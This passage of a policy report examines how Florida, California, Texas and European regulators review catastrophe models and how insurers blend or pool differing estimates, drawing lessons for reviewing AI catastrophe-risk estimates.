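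Both standards mainly require documentation. Neither limits how much of a model AI may produce or sets a maximum error rate, and the vendor decides which uses to prohibit. Other standards provide some protection, such as requiring people other than the original developers to test each component. Another new standard requires "code dives", in which the vendor traces a change in the model from the original requirement through the design to the code and its tests. This could be especially useful if AI wrote the code and nobody at the company remembers why it works as it does.

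The public will learn less than the reviewers about how vendors use AI. Vendors must publish a description of how AI helps with their software, but the first standard has no list of questions that vendors must answer publicly. Vendors will show the details of AI in the hurricane model to the Professional Team and then to the Commission in closed session. No model has yet gone through a full review under either standard.

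### What acceptance means

The Commission defines an accurate model as one that meets the standards, and a reliable model as one that gives consistent results with no known bias. It adds that accuracy "cannot necessarily mean" that a model conforms exactly to known facts, because that would contradict the nature of modeling.

The first definition is circular, since it makes "accurate" another word for "accepted". The second depends on what people have found out so far, so a model that always estimated twice the true loss could count as reliable until someone discovered the bias. In the Commission's defense, nobody can observe the true 100-year loss, so a panel that insisted on proof of accuracy could never accept any model. The Commission can reasonably judge whether competent people built the model from good data and whether the code does what they intended, but "compliant" would be a clearer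 word than "accurate" for a model that passes such a review.

In its advertising, Cotality, one of the model vendors, calls the review a "rigorous certification process". This describes the procedure fairly, but a homeowner could easily take it to mean that the state has confirmed the estimate behind their premium.

Neither definition requires models to agree. The Commission reviews each one separately, and team members may not discuss other vendors' models during an inspection. The Commission's *Professional Team Report* (2025) on Moody's and its *Professional Team Report* (2025) on Impact Forecasting show how differently vendors can revise their estimates in the same round:

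| Vendor | Deficiencies | Change in Florida's average annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's | 2 | +1.2% |
| Verisk | 3 | +8.1% |
| Impact Forecasting | 1 | +20.1% |

All three vendors had added storms up to 2022, and the Commission accepted all three models. Impact Forecasting had also changed much more of its model than the other two, including its damage functions. A large revision isn't necessarily a bad sign, because the old figure may have been too low. The deficiencies had little to do with the size of these changes. Impact Forecasting's only deficiency was a table with empty cells, while Moody's had failed to respond to a standard on its storm record and to define some building classes. Moody's also had to correct the sign of one of the changes it reported.

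Accepted models can rest on different assumptions about whether past hurricane frequencies are a good guide to present risk. In July 2023, Applied Research Associates announced that the Commission had accepted its model, the first to account for climate change (ARA, 2023). Other accepted models used long-term historical frequencies. The standards allow both approaches if the vendor can justify its choice. This leaves room for new science, but it means the Commission has not settled one of the most important disagreements about hurricane risk.

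An acceptance also applies only to one version of a model, with specified settings, for pricing residential insurance in Florida, and it expires. An insurer that used the same model for offices in Texas could not rely on the Commission's finding.

### Who sits on the Commission

The Commission has 12 seats. In its November 2025 report, five were vacant:

| Seats | Who fills them | Status in November 2025 |
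|---|---|---|
| Insurance consumer advocate; heads of the hurricane fund's operations, Citizens and the emergency management agency; actuary from the hurricane fund's advisory council | Holders of these posts (two may send a deputy) | All filled |
| Actuary from the state insurance regulator | The regulator's director | Filled |
| Structural engineer from a state university | Governor | Filled |
| Actuary from a large home insurer | Chief Financial Officer | Vacant |
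| State university experts in insurance finance, statistics, computer systems and meteorology | Chief Financial Officer | All vacant |

These five members leave when the term of the Chief Financial Officer, an elected state official, ends, so all their seats can become vacant at once. It is unclear whether anyone has filled them since November 2025. Even if someone has, the seats could become vacant again in January 2027, when the current term ends and the Commission plans to examine the next submissions.

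The Commission needs seven members for a quorum, and only seven seats were filled, so it could not have voted if any member had been absent. With all seven present, four votes would have been enough to accept a model.

The loss of expertise is probably more serious. The Commission judges whether a model is appropriate, and it had no expert in meteorology or statistics. The Professional Team still had three meteorologists and two statisticians, so somebody would have noticed an obvious mistake in those fields, but under the rules, the team's job is only to verify information and make observations.

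The Commission is more independent of vendors than of the models' users. Vendors have no seat on it. State staff choose the Professional Team, and the state pays for its work. Members, inspectors and vendors may not contact one another directly outside the review. However, the hurricane fund and Citizens both have seats, and both use the models to set their premiums. The Commission accepts that "general conflicts of interest are inherent" in a panel of this kind. A member has to stand aside only if they, a relative, a business associate or their employer would directly gain or lose from the vote.

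### The next round, and the models that drop out

Vendors had until the beginning of November 2026 to submit models under the 2025 standards. The Commission plans to examine the submissions in January 2027, and the Professional Team will make its visits between January and April. Second inspections will follow in April and May if necessary, and the final votes will take place from May to July. Acceptances will expire on November 1, 2029.

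The Commission's report lists every model it has accepted since 1996 but no rejections or withdrawals, so it is hard to tell how often models fail review. Verisk's model has passed under all 21 sets of standards from 1996 to 2023. Two early vendors, E.W. Blanch and Tillinghast–Towers Perrin, disappear from the list by 2001, and the report doesn't give a reason.

In a more recent case, the Commission accepted ARA's models under 17 consecutive sets of standards, from 1999 to 2021, but the list shows no acceptance under the 2023 standards. In June 2025, Insurance Journal still counted ARA among seven vendors with accepted models, and reported that acceptances under the 2021 standards would expire that November. The team's letter to Verisk names ARA once where it should name Verisk, probably because somebody reused another letter. This suggests ARA had entered the same round, but it doesn't show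 whether ARA withdrew, failed or took longer than the others.

A long list of acceptances could mean that vendors prepare well, that the standards are easy to meet, or that weak models drop out before the vote. A vendor that withdraws a model has to wait for the next set of standards, just as it would after a failed appeal, but it avoids a public defeat. Without the number of submissions, nobody can calculate a pass rate.

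### What an AI review could copy

Secrecy would be at least as difficult a problem for reviewers of AI risk estimates. A developer's test results may reveal what an unreleased system can do, or help somebody plan an attack. Florida's solution would work well here. All developers would answer the same public questions, and reviewers bound to confidentiality would see the material that can't be published. The people who vote on whether to accept an estimate should see that material too, as their counterparts in Florida have been able to since 2005.

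A public body should choose and pay the inspectors, and they should watch the calculations run. For the ransomware model, for example, they could repeat the 100,000 draws using the experts' original answers. They couldn't reproduce an expert's judgment, but they could check that the modelers hadn't left out any inconvenient answers.

Florida's practice of breaking down each revision would be particularly useful for AI risk estimates. Suppose a developer lowers its estimate of the yearly risk of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. A breakdown would show whether the estimate fell because of better safeguards, which reduce the danger itself, or because of new test results or a different choice of experts, which do not.

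Reviewers could also look for errors that cancel out. AI modelers have no insurance claims from past catastrophes to match, but they may still be tempted to adjust one probability until the total is close to what their colleagues believe. Asking for separate evidence for each step would make this harder.

An AI review body could easily avoid some of Florida's weaknesses by staggering its members' terms and publishing every rejection and withdrawal. The timetable would be harder to adapt, because Florida takes about 20 months from adopting its standards to the last votes, and an AI developer may release several new systems in that time.

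The content of the standards is the biggest obstacle to reviewing AI risk estimates this way. Meteorologists, engineers and actuaries broadly agree on what a hurricane model should contain, so Florida's inspectors can check compliance without judging whether a model is appropriate. AI researchers have no such agreement, so a review that checked only documents and code could accept estimates of 0.01 percent and 10 percent for the same risk, as long as both were well documented. An AI review would therefore need a rule, which Florida lacks, requiring modelers to identify and publish the assumptions responsible when two accepted estimates of the same risk differ by more than, say, a factor of 10.

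## Other forms of model review and what they leave out

Florida sends experts to inspect hurricane models, and it has a public model that regulators can compare with the private ones. Other authorities check models differently. California lets outsiders question the vendor of a wildfire model if they promise confidentiality. Texas's insurer of last resort relies on Florida's review. American actuarial standards and European insurance law make the users of a model responsible for checking it.

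| Form of review | Who reviews | What they see | What the public sees | Time | What a pass permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's wildfire procedure | A state official, with outside participants | Confidential documents, demonstrations, test results | A set of required information, once an insurer files rates | About six months | Rate filings with an agreed list of disclosures |
| Reliance on Florida | The insurer's actuary | Vendors' documents and Florida submissions | Florida submissions, the insurer's results | No separate review | Use in the insurer's own rate study |
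| Public model as a benchmark | The regulator | Results from both models | The public model's submission | Years to build, then little per comparison | Nothing by itself |
| Actuarial Standard of Practice 38 | The actuary who uses the model | Whatever the vendor provides | The actuary's disclosures, if the report is public | Part of each job | Reliance on the model in professional work |
| Solvency II | The insurer, then its supervisor | The insurer's whole risk model | A summary in a yearly report | Up to six months from a complete application | Use of the model to set required capital |

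### California's wildfire procedure

California was the last state to let insurers base rates on forward-looking catastrophe models instead of past losses, according to the news site LAist. Under rules that took effect in December 2024, insurers may use wildfire models if they also cover more homes in areas where insurance has become scarce. *The First PRID*, by the fire engineer Wittasek, puts the main requirement at a market share in those areas equal to 85 percent of the insurer's statewide share. An insurer with 10 percent of the state's policies would need to write 8.5 percent of the policies in those areas.

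The state calls its review a "pre-application required information determination", or PRID. Anyone can ask for one. An official called the model advisor decides whether to hold it, and outsiders then have five business days to apply to take part.

The California Code of Regulations' *Pre-Application Required Information Determination ("PRID") Procedure* lets these participants demand documents and testimony from the vendor and cross-examine its experts. In return, they agree not to share confidential material with anyone, including uninvolved colleagues, and to return or destroy it afterward. The advisor normally has to finish within 105 business days of the order that protects the vendor's secrets. Unlike Florida, where only the Professional Team and the Commission see those secrets, California also shows them to people who want to prove the model wrong.

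Reviewers work from the California Department of Insurance's *Wildfire Catastrophe Model Checklist* (2025), which contains technical guidelines, a list of disclosures and test cases for the vendor to run. Verisk, the first vendor to go through the process, applied on January 2, 2025, the day the procedure opened. The outside participants were the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, a climate and energy program at Stanford University and an economist from the research organization RAND.

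The model advisor, Kara Voss, held 13 meetings with Verisk and the participants, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Public Notice of the Issuance of a Pre-Application Required Information Determination (PRID)* (2025). Voss also had Verisk run the model with different vegetation, building features and policy terms, and found that the results were consistent with the company's description of its methods. The review ended with a determination on July 24.

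Tests like these can catch a coding error or a model that gives homeowners no credit for clearing brush, but they can't show whether the overall level of losses is right. A model that doubled every loss would still show the correct percentage reduction in losses from clearing brush.

The Los Angeles wildfires could have served as a fresh test of Verisk's damage estimates. They broke out days after the company applied, so it could not have adjusted the submitted model to fit them. The fires destroyed more than 16,000 structures and caused $30 billion to $35 billion of insured losses, according to Insurance Journal's *California Department of Insurance Completes Final Review of Wildfire Model* (2025). The Department's notice does not mention comparing the model's estimates with these losses.

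By August 1, the California Department of Insurance had also finished reviewing models from Karen Clark & Company and Moody's. The Department announced in *Department of Insurance expanding coverage for Californians who need it most* (2025) that all insurers could use the three models.

A determination has less legal force than that announcement suggests. It settles what an insurer must disclose about the model, for four years or until the vendor substantially changes it. It is not a decision by the state's insurance commissioner, and the insurer must still justify its rates. The California Department of Insurance's *PRID Procedure Q&A* (2025) describes the procedure as voluntary, so an insurer can file rates based on a model that has never been through it. Even so, Moody's calls the procedure a "certification process" in its disclosures.

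### The objections to secrecy

Consumer Watchdog's *Broken Promise* calls the review "a secretive, closed-door process" without proper safeguards. The California Department of Insurance responds that the review was thorough and open to public participation. It also held a public webinar on each model, according to its *Insurance Model Advisor and Pre-Application Required Information Determination Procedure*.

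Outsiders took part in the review, but they can't tell anyone what they learned. A participant who finds a flaw has to persuade the model advisor to put the relevant material on the list of required disclosures. Anything left off the list stays secret, even when an insurer later uses the model and the public can challenge the insurer's rates.

The required disclosures also stay confidential until an insurer files rates based on the model. The Department says this leaves the vendor in control, since a vendor can presumably refuse to let anyone file. *Department of Insurance Allows Insurers to Base Rates on Wildfire Models* (Torres, October 2025) reported that the three models' methods were still not public. The Department has since begun the promised publication, posting disclosures on its website from Moody's and from Karen Clark & Company (*KCC US Wildfire Reference Model Version 3.0*, 2025).

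Torres also reports Consumer Watchdog's concern about who owns the vendors. Berkshire Hathaway, which owns the insurer GEICO, is the largest shareholder in Moody's. This could give Moody's a reason to favor models that support higher rates, but it doesn't show that the wildfire model is biased. The procedure requires participants to disclose their commercial interests, but otherwise it covers only the model itself.

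The payment rules may be a bigger problem than ownership. Consumer groups can recover their costs from an insurer, but only after it has filed rates using the determination and the state has ruled on them. Wittasek imagines a group that spends $200,000 on lawyers and waits two years for the money, or never gets it. If the model fails the review, insurers have no determination to use, so a group that helps stop a bad model apparently has no right to payment.

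### Cotality's attempts

Cotality has an accepted hurricane model in Florida, but its wildfire model, released in 2022, failed its first review in California. The review began on March 3, 2025, and Voss ended it on May 30, before reaching the model's damage calculations. The California Department of Insurance's *Declination to Specify Required Model Information* (2025) cites the rule that models must use the best available science, including on fire prevention, but gives no details of where the model fell short. Because the evidence was confidential, the public can't tell whether the fault was serious. Three weeks later, the Department held a webinar explaining the same model.

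Unlike in Florida, insurers may still use a model after a refusal if they publicly produce whatever information the commissioner asks for, but they don't know in advance how much that will be.

Cotality applied again with a new version that November. *Initiation of PRID Procedure* (Voss, 2026) lists five outside participants, three from an insurance agency and two from a neighborhood fire-safety group. Consumer Watchdog took part in the first review but not this one. Local knowledge of fire prevention is useful, but with no university or well-funded advocacy group taking part, Cotality probably faced fewer hard questions about its mathematics.

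The second review began on January 5, 2026, and under the normal time limits it should have ended around mid-July. In August, Intelligent Insurer's *Third time lucky?* (2026) reported that Cotality was making "yet another attempt" with a new model. This implies that the second review also produced no determination, but it is unclear whether Voss refused one or Cotality withdrew.

The procedure may also become less important. The incoming insurance commissioner, Jane Kim, plans state-run wildfire insurance, according to *New California Insurance Commissioner's Bold Plan For State-Run Wildfire Insurance* (Ding, 2026). But a state insurer would still have to estimate its losses, and somebody would have to check the estimate.

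### Texas relies on Florida

The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association bases its rates partly on four hurricane models, and the highest estimate of its hurricane losses is about 40 percent above the lowest. Murphy writes that the association "has not directly verified the accuracy" of any of the models. It relies on the vendors' documents and their submissions to Florida.

This division of labor is sensible because the association would otherwise have to hire its own meteorologists and engineers to repeat Florida's work, and vendors might not let them see the code. Similarly, many hurricane-prone states ask whether Florida has reviewed a model and have been more likely to accept one that passed, according to the American Academy of Actuaries.

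But Florida accepts a model one version at a time, and only for homes in Florida. Murphy says only that "versions of" the four models have passed there. Florida's reviewers also had little reason to check how well the models describe storms and houses in Texas.

If several states rely on one review, they also have only one chance to notice a mistake. Suppose a review catches 80 percent of serious errors. If five states each reviewed a model independently, they would all miss the same error about once in 3,000 cases, compared with once in five if they relied on a single review.

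Texas is partly protected because its insurance code requires the association to consider at least 30 years of actual experience, so the models are never the only basis for its rates. A government that relied on another country's review of an AI risk estimate would have no such record. It would at least need to check that the review covered the same version of the AI system, with the same safeguards.

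### A public model as a benchmark

Florida's insurance regulator commissioned the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model from the state's universities and uses it to check insurers' rate filings. The state has paid for most of the work, and insurers can pay to use the model. Florida International University leads the project, with scientists from several other universities and a federal hurricane laboratory.

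The public model goes through the same inspection as the private ones. In its report on the May 2025 visit, the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology lists 14 people on the university side, compared with 48 for Verisk. Most of the eight new staff members were students. The model still used repair costs from 2008, and its developers had not checked its estimates of interior damage against any observations later than 2004. The inspectors discussed the reasons for using such old data and found that the model met the standard.

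The model's estimate of Florida's average annual loss had risen by only 0.8 percent since the previous version because two larger changes had mostly offset each other. New storm data raised it by 4.2 percent. The model assumes that owners have replaced any roof at least 25 years old, so the estimate fell by 3.5 percent as more houses passed that age. If many owners had put off replacing their roofs, their houses would be more vulnerable than the model assumed.

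A regulator can use a benchmark like this to find outliers. If an insurer's figure is twice the public model's, the regulator has a reason to ask why, and can run the same homes through the public model to look for the cause. Karen Clark & Company's low flood figure for Florida stood out in the same way.

But the benchmark may be wrong, and it relies on the same storm record as the models, so it shares any errors in that record. Vendors may be tempted to stay close to the public estimate to avoid questions, which would make the models agree more without making them more accurate.

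Before California adopted its review procedure, the state's consumer groups asked for a public wildfire model. Public Citizen's *Testimony* called the planned review "vague and constricted" and suggested a public model as a "comparison tool". According to Consumer Watchdog (2024), the Department changed its draft rules in response to insurers and vendors, but told consumer groups only that the rules would not prohibit a public model.

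In 2025, California's insurance commissioner at the time, Ricardo Lara, sponsored a law to create a public wildfire model. *The California Public Wildfire Model*, from the California Department of Insurance, describes a plan for a group of universities to build it with a state grant. The Department asked for applications by June 22, 2026, and expected to award the grant in October, so a working model is probably years away. According to Consumer Watchdog, the law requires public access to the model's programs, data and algorithms. That would let outsiders rerun the model with different assumptions, which they can't do with a private model even after its vendor has published the required disclosures.

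### Making the user answerable

American actuaries must follow Actuarial Standard of Practice 38 when they use a catastrophe model. The standard requires them to understand the basics of how the model works and to judge whether it suits the task and has been properly validated. They must also decide how far to rely on experts, taking into account any important disagreements among them. The profession can discipline an actuary who ignores the standard.

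This should prevent careless use, such as running a model built for houses on a portfolio of offices. It is less likely to catch a scientific error, because the actuary isn't expected to redo the meteorology. The standard's former title, *Using Models Outside the Actuary's Area of Expertise*, describes this difficulty. Murphy cites the Florida submissions as the association's way of complying with the standard. A Texas homeowner's premium therefore depends on an actuary who relies on Florida's reviewers, who rely partly on experts employed by the vendor.

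The European Union's Solvency II law requires more of insurers. In effect, an insurer must hold enough capital to have a 99.5 percent chance of covering its losses over the next year. Insurers can calculate this amount with a standard formula or with their own internal model, which may include a vendor's catastrophe model. A supervisor must approve an internal model before the insurer can use it for this purpose, and decides within six months of receiving a complete application.

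An insurer has good reason to prefer a model that estimates low losses. For the imaginary insurer with five storms in its catalog, the 200-year loss is $600 million. If a rival model's estimate were $400 million and capital cost 5 percent a year, switching would save the insurer $10 million a year in capital costs.

Under Solvency II, an insurer must justify its model's data and assumptions, and people independent of the model's developers must validate the model. Each year, the insurer must also explain its actual profits and losses using the model's categories of risk. All these requirements apply even if the insurer bought the model from a vendor.

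The most unusual requirement is the "use test", under which the insurer must show that it relies on the internal model in running its business, for example when it sets prices or buys reinsurance. An insurer that kept one model for its supervisor and another for its real decisions would fail. An insurer that used a deliberately low estimate everywhere would charge too little and buy too little reinsurance, so the deception would eventually hurt it. The test does not catch honest mistakes, because an insurer can unknowingly rely on a wrong model for every decision.

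A use test would work well for AI developers. Suppose a developer tells the public that the yearly risk of a catastrophe from its systems is 0.01 percent, but its managers assume 1 percent when setting the security budget. A reviewer could find the discrepancy by comparing the public estimate with the company's internal documents, without knowing which figure was right.

### What an open AI risk model would add

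If independent researchers published a working AI risk model, with its calculations and inputs, outsiders could compare its estimates with the developers' own. For example, a developer may put the yearly risk of some catastrophe at 0.02 percent, while the open model gives 0.4 percent. The developer would then enter its own assumptions into the open model one at a time. If the estimates match when the assumed chance that safeguards fail is lowered from 20 percent to 1 percent, the disagreement is about that assumption, and reviewers can concentrate on the confidential evidence for the 1 percent figure.

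An open model would also help people who will never see that evidence. A legislator could ask how much the risk would fall if attackers had half as many opportunities, and a critic could show that the answer depends on a single doubtful number. Murray and colleagues take a step in this direction by publishing a value for each stage of an attack in their cyberattack models.

The open model would probably be built with less information about the newest systems than the developers have, so its estimate should not automatically override theirs. It would also need frequent updates. Repair costs from 2008 may still be acceptable in a hurricane model if adjusted for inflation, but test results from a 2024 AI system are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. A public body that funded the model would have to pay for permanent staff as well as the initial research.

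Some of the content might be too dangerous to publish. For example, a detailed breakdown of a biological attack could show an attacker which step they most need help with. The researchers could instead publish the overall structure with broad ranges for each input and give the details only to reviewers, but then outsiders could not check the part of the estimate that matters most.

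## Combining several estimates into one

Reviewers can accept several conflicting estimates, but an insurer can charge only one price for a policy, so somebody has to choose one or combine them. Insurers call combining models *blending*. Common blending methods look similar but can give very different results, especially for small probabilities.

### The Florida hurricane fund's formula

The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund repays insurers for part of their hurricane losses. In 2026, it pays up to $17 billion once the industry's losses from a storm exceed $11.93 billion. To set its premiums, it combines all six models the Florida Commission has accepted. According to the fund's *2026 Ratemaking Formula Report* (2026), its consultants rank the models by the average yearly loss each predicts for the fund. From lowest to highest, the models get weights of 5, 15, 30, 30, 15 and 5 percent.

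Suppose the six models predict losses of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. The fund's figure would be:

(5% × 1) + (15% × 2) + (30% × 3) + (30% × 4) + (15% × 6) + (5% × 12) = 3.95

| Method | Result | Result if the highest estimate doubles to 24 |
|---|---|---|
| The fund's weights | 3.95 | 4.55 |
| Equal weights | 4.67 | 6.67 |
| Median | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The formula limits the influence of an extreme model without ignoring it, and nobody has to decide which vendor has the best science. But the weights depend only on rank. If a vendor corrects a mistake in its model and the model moves from fourth place to sixth, its weight falls from 30 percent to 5 percent, even though the model has improved.

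The weights also depend on the number of models. In 2025, the fund used five models with weights of 5, 20, 50, 20 and 5 percent, so half of the result came from whichever model gave the middle estimate. For 2026, two models were added and one was removed, making six, and the two middle estimates now share 60 percent of the weight.

The fund also publishes a loss curve with equal weights, which it doesn't use for premiums. These are the two estimates of insured losses from a single hurricane in Florida:

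| Return period | The fund's weights | Equal weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $11.4 billion | $13.1 billion | 15% |
| 25 years | $27.6 billion | $31.0 billion | 12% |
| 100 years | $67.8 billion | $75.5 billion | 11% |
| 250 years | $99.9 billion | $109.0 billion | 9% |
| 1,000 years | $172.0 billion | $173.9 billion | 1% |

Equal weights give higher losses throughout, probably because the highest models are further from the middle than the lowest ones, as in the invented example. The fund's coverage ends when industry losses reach about $30.9 billion. The area under each curve between $11.93 billion and $30.9 billion shows how much the fund should expect to pay. By this measure, equal weights would raise the fund's expected yearly payments by about 15 percent, or roughly $140 million.

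The fund warns that changes in the weights "may have an amplified impact" on estimates of losses above its layer of coverage. One likely reason is that the ranking is based only on the losses that the fund would pay. Suppose the fund's expected payments are about $1 billion a year in both the fourth- and fifth-ranked models, but the models' 250-year losses are $80 billion and $140 billion. A tiny revision could swap their ranks and move 15 percent of the total weight from one to the other. The fund's expected payments would hardly change, but if the fund averages the models' losses, the blended 250-year loss would jump by $9 billion. An insurer that used the fund's curve to plan for very large storms could mistake this jump for a change in hurricane risk. The fund suggests that the equal-weight curve may be more stable for losses that large.

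The fund uses a plain average of four models to divide the total premium among ZIP Codes and types of construction. It uses a different rule to set the total.

### The bills to require averaging

Three bills in Florida's 2026 legislative session would have set a rule for combining models. The Florida Senate's *SB 1448* (2026) would have required the hurricane losses in the fund's premiums to come from "averaging the results of all the catastrophe models accepted" by the Florida Commission. The Florida House of Representatives' *HB 1053* (2026) had the same clause, and BillTrack50 (2026), a service that tracks legislation, lists a similar requirement in a third bill, HB 1349.

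None of the three bills passed. HB 1053 was withdrawn on January 6, before its formal introduction. The other two died in committee on March 13, according to the Florida Senate.

The Senate bill didn't require the models to have equal weights, so the fund could have argued that it was already averaging all six. Equal weights would have raised the fund's expected losses. Premiums might still have fallen, because the bill also suspended for a year the 25 percent that the fund adds to its premiums to build up cash.

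Requiring equal weights by law would stop anyone from choosing weights to suit a preferred result. It would also give every accepted model the same influence, even if it performs poorly for a particular purpose.

### Averaging losses or averaging probabilities

Two models can be averaged in more than one way, even with equal weights. Suppose model A gives a 100-year loss of $50 billion and a 0.01 percent yearly chance of a loss above $100 billion. Model B gives $150 billion and 4 percent. Averaging the two 100-year losses gives $100 billion. But if we average the probabilities instead, the yearly chance of a loss above $100 billion is about 2 percent, which makes $100 billion a 50-year loss.

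Calder, Couper and Lo (2013), in *Catastrophe Model Blending*, call the first method *severity blending* and the second *frequency blending*. They also distinguish arithmetic means from geometric means, which multiply the figures and take a root. This gives at least four ways to give each model half the weight:

| What the user averages | Type of mean | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100-year losses | Arithmetic | The 100-year loss is $100 billion |
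| 100-year losses | Geometric | The 100-year loss is $87 billion |
| Probabilities of exceeding $100 billion | Arithmetic | $100 billion is a 50-year loss |
| Probabilities of exceeding $100 billion | Geometric | $100 billion is a 500-year loss |

A report that mentions only a "50–50 blend" therefore omits an important detail, which is whether the weights apply to losses or to probabilities. The fund's account of how it combines its six models gives the weights but omits the same detail.

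Frequency blending with an arithmetic mean follows from a basic rule of probability. If model A has a 50 percent chance of being right and model B has the other 50 percent, the chance of a given loss is half of A's probability plus half of B's. An insurer can apply this by mixing simulated years from the two models. RMS's *Will it Blend?* (2013) gives the example of a 70–30 blend that takes 7,000 years at random from one model and 3,000 from another.

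This method keeps each simulated storm whole, so an insurer can see when one hurricane would hit its customers in both Florida and Georgia. Calder and colleagues prefer it for adding up risks across a company. Severity blending doesn't keep storms whole, but it is easy to calculate, and the weights can vary by return period, so an insurer can rely on one model for common storms and another for rare ones.

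Neither frequency blending nor severity blending always gives the higher loss. *Catastrophe Model Blending* (Mao 2015), an actuary's presentation, lists seven events from each of two models. Frequency blending keeps all 14 events and halves their probabilities. Its 1,000-year loss is 4,986, compared with 4,252 under severity blending, because model A's worst events stay in the list at full size. But its 25-year loss is lower, at 2,900 compared with 3,450.

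Averaging two exceedance curves vertically or horizontally gives the same average annual loss if both methods use arithmetic means, because the average annual loss is the area under the curve and that area is the same either way. An insurer that needs only the average annual loss can use either method. The choice can matter a lot for capital and reinsurance, which depend on the 100-year or 200-year loss.

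Calder and colleagues give a more modest argument for severity blending. If two equally good models give losses of 100 and 200, an estimate of 150 will almost certainly be wrong, but probably not very wrong. This makes sense for a single loss, but averages can hide a danger, as Calder and colleagues show with a river-crossing example adapted from Lenny Smith. Suppose three models each predict that a river is 30 centimeters deep except for a two-meter channel, but they place the channel in different spots. The average of their depths is less than 90 centimeters at every point, so someone who relied on it to wade across could drown, even though every model predicted the channel.

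### Two ways to average AI probabilities

Most forecasts of AI catastrophe estimate the probability of a harm of a fixed size, so there are no losses to average. But people combining these forecasts still have to choose a type of mean. If three forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1, 1 and 10 percent, the arithmetic mean is 3.7 percent.

The main alternative is to take the *geometric mean of odds*, where the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The three forecasters' odds are 1 to 999, 1 to 99 and 1 to 9. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives about 1 to 96, or a probability of 1.0 percent. This method is also called logarithmic pooling because it is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds.

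The arithmetic mean is clearly justified when exactly one estimate is right and nobody knows which. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the example of a question about "Cambridge". If the probability of a yes is 30 percent for the English city and 80 percent for the one in Massachusetts, and both meanings are equally likely, the combined probability of a yes is 55 percent. Frequency blending uses the same reasoning.

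*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who knows nothing about a subject and hears 1 percent from one expert and 10 percent from another. If there were 200 such questions, and the first expert were right on half of them and the second on the other half, about 11 of the events would happen. That is 5.5 percent, the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2 percent, which would predict only six or seven events.

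But forecasters usually look at the same world and weigh the same evidence differently, rather than describing separate possibilities. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets logarithmic pooling as averaging the experts' evidence. Tammet and colleagues show that logarithmic pooling gives exactly the right answer when two reports repeat the same evidence, or when both forecasters are overconfident and report log odds twice as large as they should.

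Logarithmic pooling can also handle several outcomes. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), one expert gives three outcomes probabilities of 60, 36 and 4 percent, and another gives 75, 5 and 20 percent. As odds, these are 15:9:1 and 15:1:4. Their geometric mean is 15:3:2, or 75, 15 and 10 percent, while the arithmetic mean of the probabilities would give the first outcome 67.5 percent. Logarithmic pooling gives that outcome a higher probability because it is the only one both experts considered likely.

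Another advantage of logarithmic pooling is that it gives the same result whether forecasters pool their estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose all three AI forecasters learn of an accident that was ten times as likely to happen if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. Each multiplies their odds by ten, and the logarithmic pool rises to 9.4 percent either way. With arithmetic means, pooling first gives 28 percent and updating first gives 21 percent.

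This objection to arithmetic means is weaker than it seems, because the inconsistency comes from keeping the weights equal after seeing evidence that favored one forecaster. The accident was less surprising to the forecaster who had said 10 percent, so that forecaster deserves more weight afterward. If the weights change accordingly, updating first also gives 28 percent.

The two rules also have opposite weaknesses. The highest forecast contributes nine tenths of the arithmetic mean of 3.7 percent. If that forecaster had said 50 percent, the arithmetic mean would be 17 percent, while the geometric mean of odds would be only 2.1 percent. If the lowest forecaster had instead said one in a billion, the arithmetic mean would barely change, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.0 to 0.01 percent. Both rules let one overconfident person determine the result, and which rule is safer depends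 on whether that person's forecast is too high or too low.

*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) cites studies in which logarithmic pooling did very well on real forecasts. Such studies can only use questions with known answers, so they can't show which rule is better for estimating extinction risk. Tammet and colleagues prove that for two forecasts with equal weight, both kinds of mean always fall on the same side of 50 percent, so a test that only counts correct yes-or-no predictions can't tell them apart. But decisions about catastrophes often depend on whether a risk is above 1 percent or 0.1 percent, where the rules can disagree.

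### When forecasters have separate evidence

Averages of any kind can be too cautious if the forecasters know different things. Tammet and colleagues describe two AI models that examine the same case. One sees an image and the other reads a text. If both start from 50 percent and each correctly reaches 80 percent from separate evidence, the combined probability is 94 percent, not 80 percent. In such cases the odds should be multiplied, with a correction so that the shared starting point counts only once:

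Combined odds = first odds × second odds ÷ starting odds

Suppose two AI researchers both start from a 1 percent risk, and each finds evidence that raises it to 10 percent. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 11, from 1:99 to 1:9. If the evidence is independent, the two pieces together multiply the odds by 121, which gives a combined probability of 55 percent. If both researchers read the same study, the combined probability is still 10 percent. The two forecasts are identical in both cases, so a person combining them has to know what evidence each is based on.

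The starting point matters just as much. If the forecasts of 0.1, 1 and 10 percent came from three independent sets of evidence, the formula would give these results:

| Shared starting point | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 53% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 0.009% |

If the forecasters started from 0.1 percent, two of them have found strong evidence of danger and the third has found nothing, but if they started from 10 percent, two have found strong evidence of safety. Multiplying odds is hard to justify for AI catastrophe because nobody knows the right starting point and the forecasters probably don't share one.

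A common adjustment called *extremizing* has a similar problem. It multiplies the average log odds by a number greater than 1, which moves the result away from 50 percent. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies from 2014 in which this improved scores in forecasting tournaments, perhaps because each forecaster knew only part of the evidence. But a factor of 1.5 would reduce the pooled AI risk from 1.0 percent to 0.1 percent. The adjustment assumes a starting point of 50 percent, so any lower figure counts as evidence of safety. If people started from 0.1 percent, the same forecasts would be evidence of danger, and the adjustment should raise the estimate.

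### Weighting by track record

Better forecasters should have more influence on the combined estimate. Roger Cooke's work on weighting experts by past performance dates from 1991, and researchers now apply similar ideas to language models. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) learns the weights for both arithmetic and logarithmic pooling from the models' earlier forecasts. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026), the models wager on their predictions, and the size of each wager is that prediction's weight.

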